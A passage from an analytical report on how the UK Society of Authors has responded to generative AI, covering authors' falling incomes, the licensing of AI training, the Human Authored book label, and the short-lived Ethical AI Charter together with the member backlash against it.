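The older decline makes it harder to interpret what authors say about AI. A fall of 60% over 16 years is about 5.6% a year. At that rate, the median author's income would have fallen another 16% between 2022 and 2025 even without AI. Many authors would then have truthfully reported earning less, and in 2025 AI was the obvious thing to blame. The decline also makes any loss that AI does cause more serious, since someone on £7,000 a year has very little to fall back on.

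Separating AI's effect on earnings from other causes would require a comparison group. For example, researchers could compare the earnings of commercial translators before and after 2022 with those of freelancers who have similar clients but do work that AI cannot yet do. If both groups' earnings fell equally, the cause would probably be the economy or tighter budgets, but if the translators' earnings fell much further, AI would be the most likely cause. None of the surveys in the table has this design.

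Testimony can explain how a job is changing, but more of it would not fill the gap. Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future* describes a project in which researchers spoke to 335 freelance creative workers, with the Society and three other unions as partners. CREATe's earnings surveys are more promising for measurement because its director, Martin Kretschmer, designed them to be regular and standardised. A new survey of authors would at least show whether incomes have fallen faster since 2022 than before.

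### Competition and unpaid training

The Society objects to the use of authors' work to train AI without payment, and also to publishers and other clients now buying AI output in place of that work. The surveys of lost income are almost entirely about this competition from AI output, while the Society's main copyright demands are about training.

The difference is clearest for translators. Ganley calls them "canaries in the coalmine" and says publishers now ask them to correct machine-translated text for less money, although translating from scratch is often quicker. If the developer of the translation system had bought a licence for every book it trained on, the publisher would still have the same system and the same reason to use it. The developer could spread the licence fees over millions of customers, so they would hardly change the price of translating one novel.

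Licence fees would not necessarily go to the people who had lost work, either. They go to whoever owns the rights in existing books, so a novelist with a long backlist could do fairly well even if she had never lost a commission to AI. Ganley named copywriters, translators and scriptwriters as the creators AI had affected most. Copywriters often sign their rights over to the client, and those who did would receive nothing for the use of their past work, even if they had lost work to AI.

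Many writers can see the problem, including a scriptwriter who told ALCS that by letting AI learn from old scripts "I could be doing myself out of a job". This concern may help to explain why only 48% of respondents to the ALCS survey said they would be happy to support a licence that permitted AI training, although 81% welcomed a collective scheme that paid for it. Another 17% were against the licence and 35% were unsure. Some writers may be willing to take money for training they expect to happen anyway, but not to help it happen.

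Consent offers more than payment here, because an author who refuses a licence is at least not helping to train a competitor. But refusals would protect incomes only if a great many authors refused and developers could not manage with out-of-copyright books, licensed books and whatever they had already copied. That seems unlikely for commercial translation or routine illustration, where a client may need only something adequate.

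Publishers have a much more direct influence on whether a translator gets the next commission. In the January 2024 survey, over nine in ten respondents wanted publishers to state prominently when they had used AI for tasks such as translation, editing and cover design. This would let readers and authors object, but a publisher could disclose all its AI use and still commission fewer translators.

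## The members' dispute over AI use in publishing

Even if the Society won every argument about copyright, publishers could still use AI in place of its members. In 2026 it tried to address this with two voluntary schemes. Many members welcomed the first, a label for books written by people. The second, a code of conduct for publishers and other organisations, angered so many members that the Society pulled out of it after a week.

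### The Human Authored label

The Society launched Human Authored at the London Book Fair in March 2026 with the Authors Guild, its American counterpart, which had started its own version the year before. Members register a book online and sign a declaration that they did not use generative AI to produce it. They can then print the logo on the back cover, and readers can find the book in a searchable database. The service is free, according to the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026). Only members can use it, and it covers only the text of books published since 2020.

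An author can use AI and still qualify, because the rules permit "assistive" uses such as checking grammar, brainstorming and research, as Wiggin explains. In *Human Authored*, Hemery (2026), an author who registered his books, calls AI the personal assistant he could never afford. He uses it for searches and spreadsheets, and sometimes asks it for feedback on an idea, but he would never rely on it to write.

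Brainstorming with AI is the hard case. If a novelist asks a chatbot for 20 plots and writes up the best one, she has written every sentence herself, so her book would seem to qualify as human-authored, though some readers would feel cheated. American authors complained about the part of the Authors Guild's certification terms that allowed AI brainstorming and outlining, and the Guild responded with *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Guild also allows a "de minimis" (very small) amount of AI-generated text in a certified book.

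The British scheme relies mainly on the author's signed declaration. The Authors Guild also verifies identities through an outside company, which makes it harder to register a book under somebody else's name but does not show how the author wrote it. Even an honest declaration can be wrong. Hachette withdrew a horror novel by Mia Ballard over concerns about AI. Ballard denied using it herself but said that an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier, self-published version had used it, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026).

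The Society presented the label as a stopgap. It thought technology companies should label what their systems generate, and authors who avoided AI should label their own work only "until that happens". Ganley said that online retailers were responsible too.

The label could also cast suspicion on books without it. In *Proud to be a Human Author*, Edwards (2026) worries about this because most of his novels predate 2020 and cannot carry the logo. The scheme's website states that a book's absence from the register does not mean it is AI-generated, but few bookshop customers will have read it. For now the risk is small, because the logo is rare. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that by 10 September more than 1,400 authors, about one member in nine, had registered over 2,000 books.

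The Society hopes to extend the label to illustrated works and to non-members, so it evidently does not expect technology companies to take over soon. Dillon's update also describes a writers' conference in June where all the panellists, when asked, said they would not use AI in their work. Dillon called this "music to our ears". The Society launched its Charter five weeks after she wrote the update.

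### What the Charter contained

The Society wrote the Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries with the Creators' Rights Alliance, the Authors Guild and the national authors' organisations of Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Davis (2026) announced the charter on 14 October in *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter*. Only organisations could sign, including publishers, agents, producers, prize bodies and trade associations. To sign, an organisation's legal representative had to fill in a short web form.

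Each signatory made four general commitments:

- to promote responsible and ethical use of generative AI, balancing its benefits against its effects on people and the planet
- to follow best practice on AI ethics, including UNESCO's ten principles and a version of the CLEAR framework
- to use AI "for good" where it used it at all, for example to widen access or help creators reach new audiences
- to be mindful of the impact on jobs, livelihoods and the environment

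Publishers would probably accept all of these commitments, and a breach of any of them would be hard to prove. The practical steps were more specific. Signatories would train their staff, assess the risks of each proposed use, including its effect on creators, and publish a policy explaining where they did and did not use generative AI. They would favour developers that license their training data "where viable alternatives exist", and disclose when AI-generated content formed a material part of a published work. In return, they would expect authors to tell them when AI had materially shaped a manuscript.

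The step on consent mattered most to authors, but its wording is unclear. Signatories promised to seek a creator's consent before using their work to train a model or to generate a new work from it. They also promised not to use existing or commissioned work in generative AI systems without the rightsholder's permission. Taken literally, the second promise would stop an editor from pasting a submitted novel into a chatbot for a summary. But a sentence between the two promises only requires signatories to describe their "other AI-assisted workflows" on their websites, and an editor might reasonably count the summary as one of these. The rightsholder is also not always the creator. A publisher to which an illustrator had assigned her copyright could give itself permission to use her work.

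The Charter's drafters called it a "voluntary code", and its commitments came with no inspections, deadlines or penalties. The first seven signatories were the Society, its three national counterparts, the publisher Alma Books, and the organisations Common Field and Etched Tech. The Authors Guild and the Creators' Rights Alliance had helped write the Charter but were not among them, and neither were any of the largest publishers.

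### Ganley's defence

The Society posted the Charter on social media, and members reacted furiously. Ganley (2026) replied in *CEO Blog* the next day and began by apologising that the Society had "clearly failed to communicate its purpose".

She argued that a growing number of publishing organisations already use generative AI "in the shadows", where nobody can monitor it or understand its effects. In her view, the Society cannot protect authors alone, so it needs these organisations to state publicly whether, where and how they use AI. Opponents of AI could then press them to limit the harm. She gave data analysis and summarisation as examples of uses that other organisations see a case for.

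Her argument is better than her critics allowed. Translators who accept a job today may not know whether the publisher plans to feed their work into an AI system. A published policy would tell them before they signed the contract, and the Society could cite it if the publisher broke it. Trade unions routinely negotiate over things they dislike. A union that bargains over redundancy pay has not endorsed redundancies, and its members would get less money if it refused to discuss them.

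Ganley did not name any organisation that was using AI secretly or estimate how many were. Secret use is plausible, though, because publishers that expect a furious response to any admission have good reason to keep quiet. According to the University of Liverpool article written after the Ballard affair, distrust likewise pushes authors' use of AI further into secrecy.

Prominent supporters of the Charter included Tracy Chevalier and Kazuo Ishiguro. Chevalier complained of authors who get AI to write their books and of publishers who issue AI-generated works with no author, and she called the Charter a step towards transparency. Ishiguro, who had signed the Society's open letter about Meta, wanted principles "around which we can rally" and which members could "debate and continue to review". Many members would have preferred to debate the principles first.

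### KJ Charles's objections

The novelist KJ Charles published the fullest criticism, *Ethical GenAI and the Society of Authors*, on 16 October. She wrote that, as far as she could see, none of the authors' organisations had consulted their members before signing in their names.

Ganley's post does not mention any consultation. The management committee sets policy, so the Society did not need a vote, but it had held one on AI before. Publishers Weekly's *Members Leave U.K.'s Society of Authors Over Gaza Resolution* reported that the general meeting of May 2024 considered a resolution on AI, as well as others on fossil fuels and Gaza. The AI resolution was about writing letters to technology companies, which hardly any author would oppose. The Society did not ask its members about the Charter, which was much more contentious. Members also could not easily find out how the committee had reached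 its decision. When the Charter came out, the newest minutes on the Society's website were from March.

Charles also objected that the Charter conceded "by its very existence" that ethical use of generative AI is possible. She agreed with Ganley's statement that it is not, and could not see how the same organisation had endorsed both the statement and the Charter. The drafters had tried to prevent this reading by writing in the preamble that they did not dismiss concerns about unlicensed training, lost work or the environment, and that truly ethical AI would depend on correcting those problems. But the title includes the phrase "Ethical AI Use", and a publisher advertising its signature would quote the title.

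Her most damaging criticism was that any publisher could claim the Society's approval by filling in a form, and nobody would check what it did afterwards. She argued that publishers who use AI to save money on staff and freelances already know that this puts people out of work, because that is the purpose. She thought it naive to expect a charter to change their minds.

The Charter required each signatory to publish a policy, and anyone could check whether it had, so Charles goes too far when she writes that the Charter required no action. Ganley's case also doesn't depend on changing publishers' minds about ethics, since a cynical publisher can still disclose what it does.

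A cynical publisher would not sign the charter. The organisations most likely to volunteer are those with the least to hide, while those Ganley described as being in the shadows could decline to join. A charter can overcome this problem only if so many publishers join that staying out looks suspicious. Vanessa Fox O'Loughlin, the chair of the Society's board, seems to have had this in mind when she said she would encourage all her own publishers to sign. Thousands of authors making the same request might have persuaded enough publishers to join, but the Society had not first asked its members whether they were willing to do so.

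### Whether the Society's position had changed

Ganley wrote on 15 October that the Society's position on generative AI "remains unchanged". Her statements over the previous two years make this hard to accept in full.

| Date | Where | What Ganley said about using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or later | Essay for The Writing Platform | It is a "virtual collaborator", and authors are "not against AI per se" |
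| November 2025 | Evidence to the Lords committee | Authors are "not against AI" |
| 14 October 2026 | Launch of the Charter | The Charter is a step towards defining "ethical and responsible AI" |
| 15 October 2026 | CEO blog | "There can never be any truly ethical use of generative AI" |

Writing in *AI*, Ganley praises Hannah Silva's *My Child, the Algorithm*, which Silva wrote partly through conversations with an early language model. Ganley predicts that AI will improve our lives "in myriad ways" and sees gains in using it as a creative collaborator. She objects to companies taking authors' work without permission or payment, and fears that AI-generated books will cut into sales, but she treats both as problems that better rules could reduce. The essay is undated but mentions a survey from January 2025.

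Ganley has been consistent on copyright. In the essay, the October post, and her article telling Fabian Society readers that copyright needs no changes, she demands that technology companies respect authors' rights. If "position" means the Society's demands of government and AI companies, it has stayed the same.

Her view of whether anyone should use the technology has hardened a great deal. The prediction about better lives is her own, and in October she counted herself among "those of us who vehemently oppose the use of generative AI", even if the essay otherwise describes what authors think and the blog post describes what the Society thinks. Her reasons in the blog post, which include unlicensed training, environmental damage and harm to disempowered communities, would also apply to the model Silva used. She was entitled to change her mind, but she presented a new view as an old one.

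Ganley's statement that "we do not encourage generative AI use" contradicts the Charter itself more sharply. The Charter, which the Society had published the day before, aimed in part "to encourage the ethical adoption of generative AI services" where the use had a clear purpose and the risks had been assessed. As a signatory, the Society had also promised to promote such use. Members who took this for encouragement had read the document correctly, so the problem was more than poor communication.

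The Society would also have difficulty maintaining that no use of AI can be truly ethical. About a fifth of the respondents to its 2024 survey had used AI in their work, and its own label accepts books whose authors used AI for research. On that view, the Society is certifying some books that relied on unethical research. It could more easily defend the view that AI companies acted wrongly and that authors may still disagree about whether to use the resulting tools.

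### The withdrawal and the general meeting

The Society then used its *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) to ask members whether a charter that "encourages accountability" around AI in publishing had any value in principle. Members could answer yes or no, or say they were undecided. The Society also asked what changes they wanted, and suggested removing "ethical" from the charter's title or replacing the word "promote".

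Those edits would have dealt with much of the objection to the wording but would not have added any checks, although members could propose some in the space for comments. The first question was also too easy to be informative, since a member could favour accountability and still detest this Charter. The Society had to decide whether to remain a signatory, but the form had no question about this.

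On 21 October, while the form was still open, Davis announced that the Society would withdraw from the Charter "to allow time to listen to members' views and concerns". The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) attributed the decision to members' reaction. Nobody has shown that most members opposed the Charter. The angriest responses came on Bluesky, which is no more representative of the membership than the Society's surveys. But the Charter depended on authors' goodwill, so it could not survive a public revolt by even a large minority of them.

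The Society left open a return to a revised version of the Charter. Ganley said it would pause, listen and take members' views back to its Charter partners, according to Entangled Text's *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), a report on the website of a company that sells AI writing tools.

The Society did not promise in either announcement that members would get a vote at the annual general meeting on 19 November. By 5 December 2026, no public record of the meeting's outcome had been found, nor any public statement by the other signatories about the Society's withdrawal. It is therefore unclear whether they still support the Charter or would accept changes to it.

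The label has fared better. The Writers' Union of Canada, one of the Charter's first signatories, opened Human Authored to its almost 3,000 members in late November, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). The article also reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure.

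A contract would address Charles's complaint about enforcement better than a revised charter could. If a publisher promised in a translator's contract not to put her work through an AI system, she could sue if it broke the promise, and the Society would not have to label anyone ethical. But the publisher would have to agree to the clause, and a translator who is already short of work is badly placed to insist on it.
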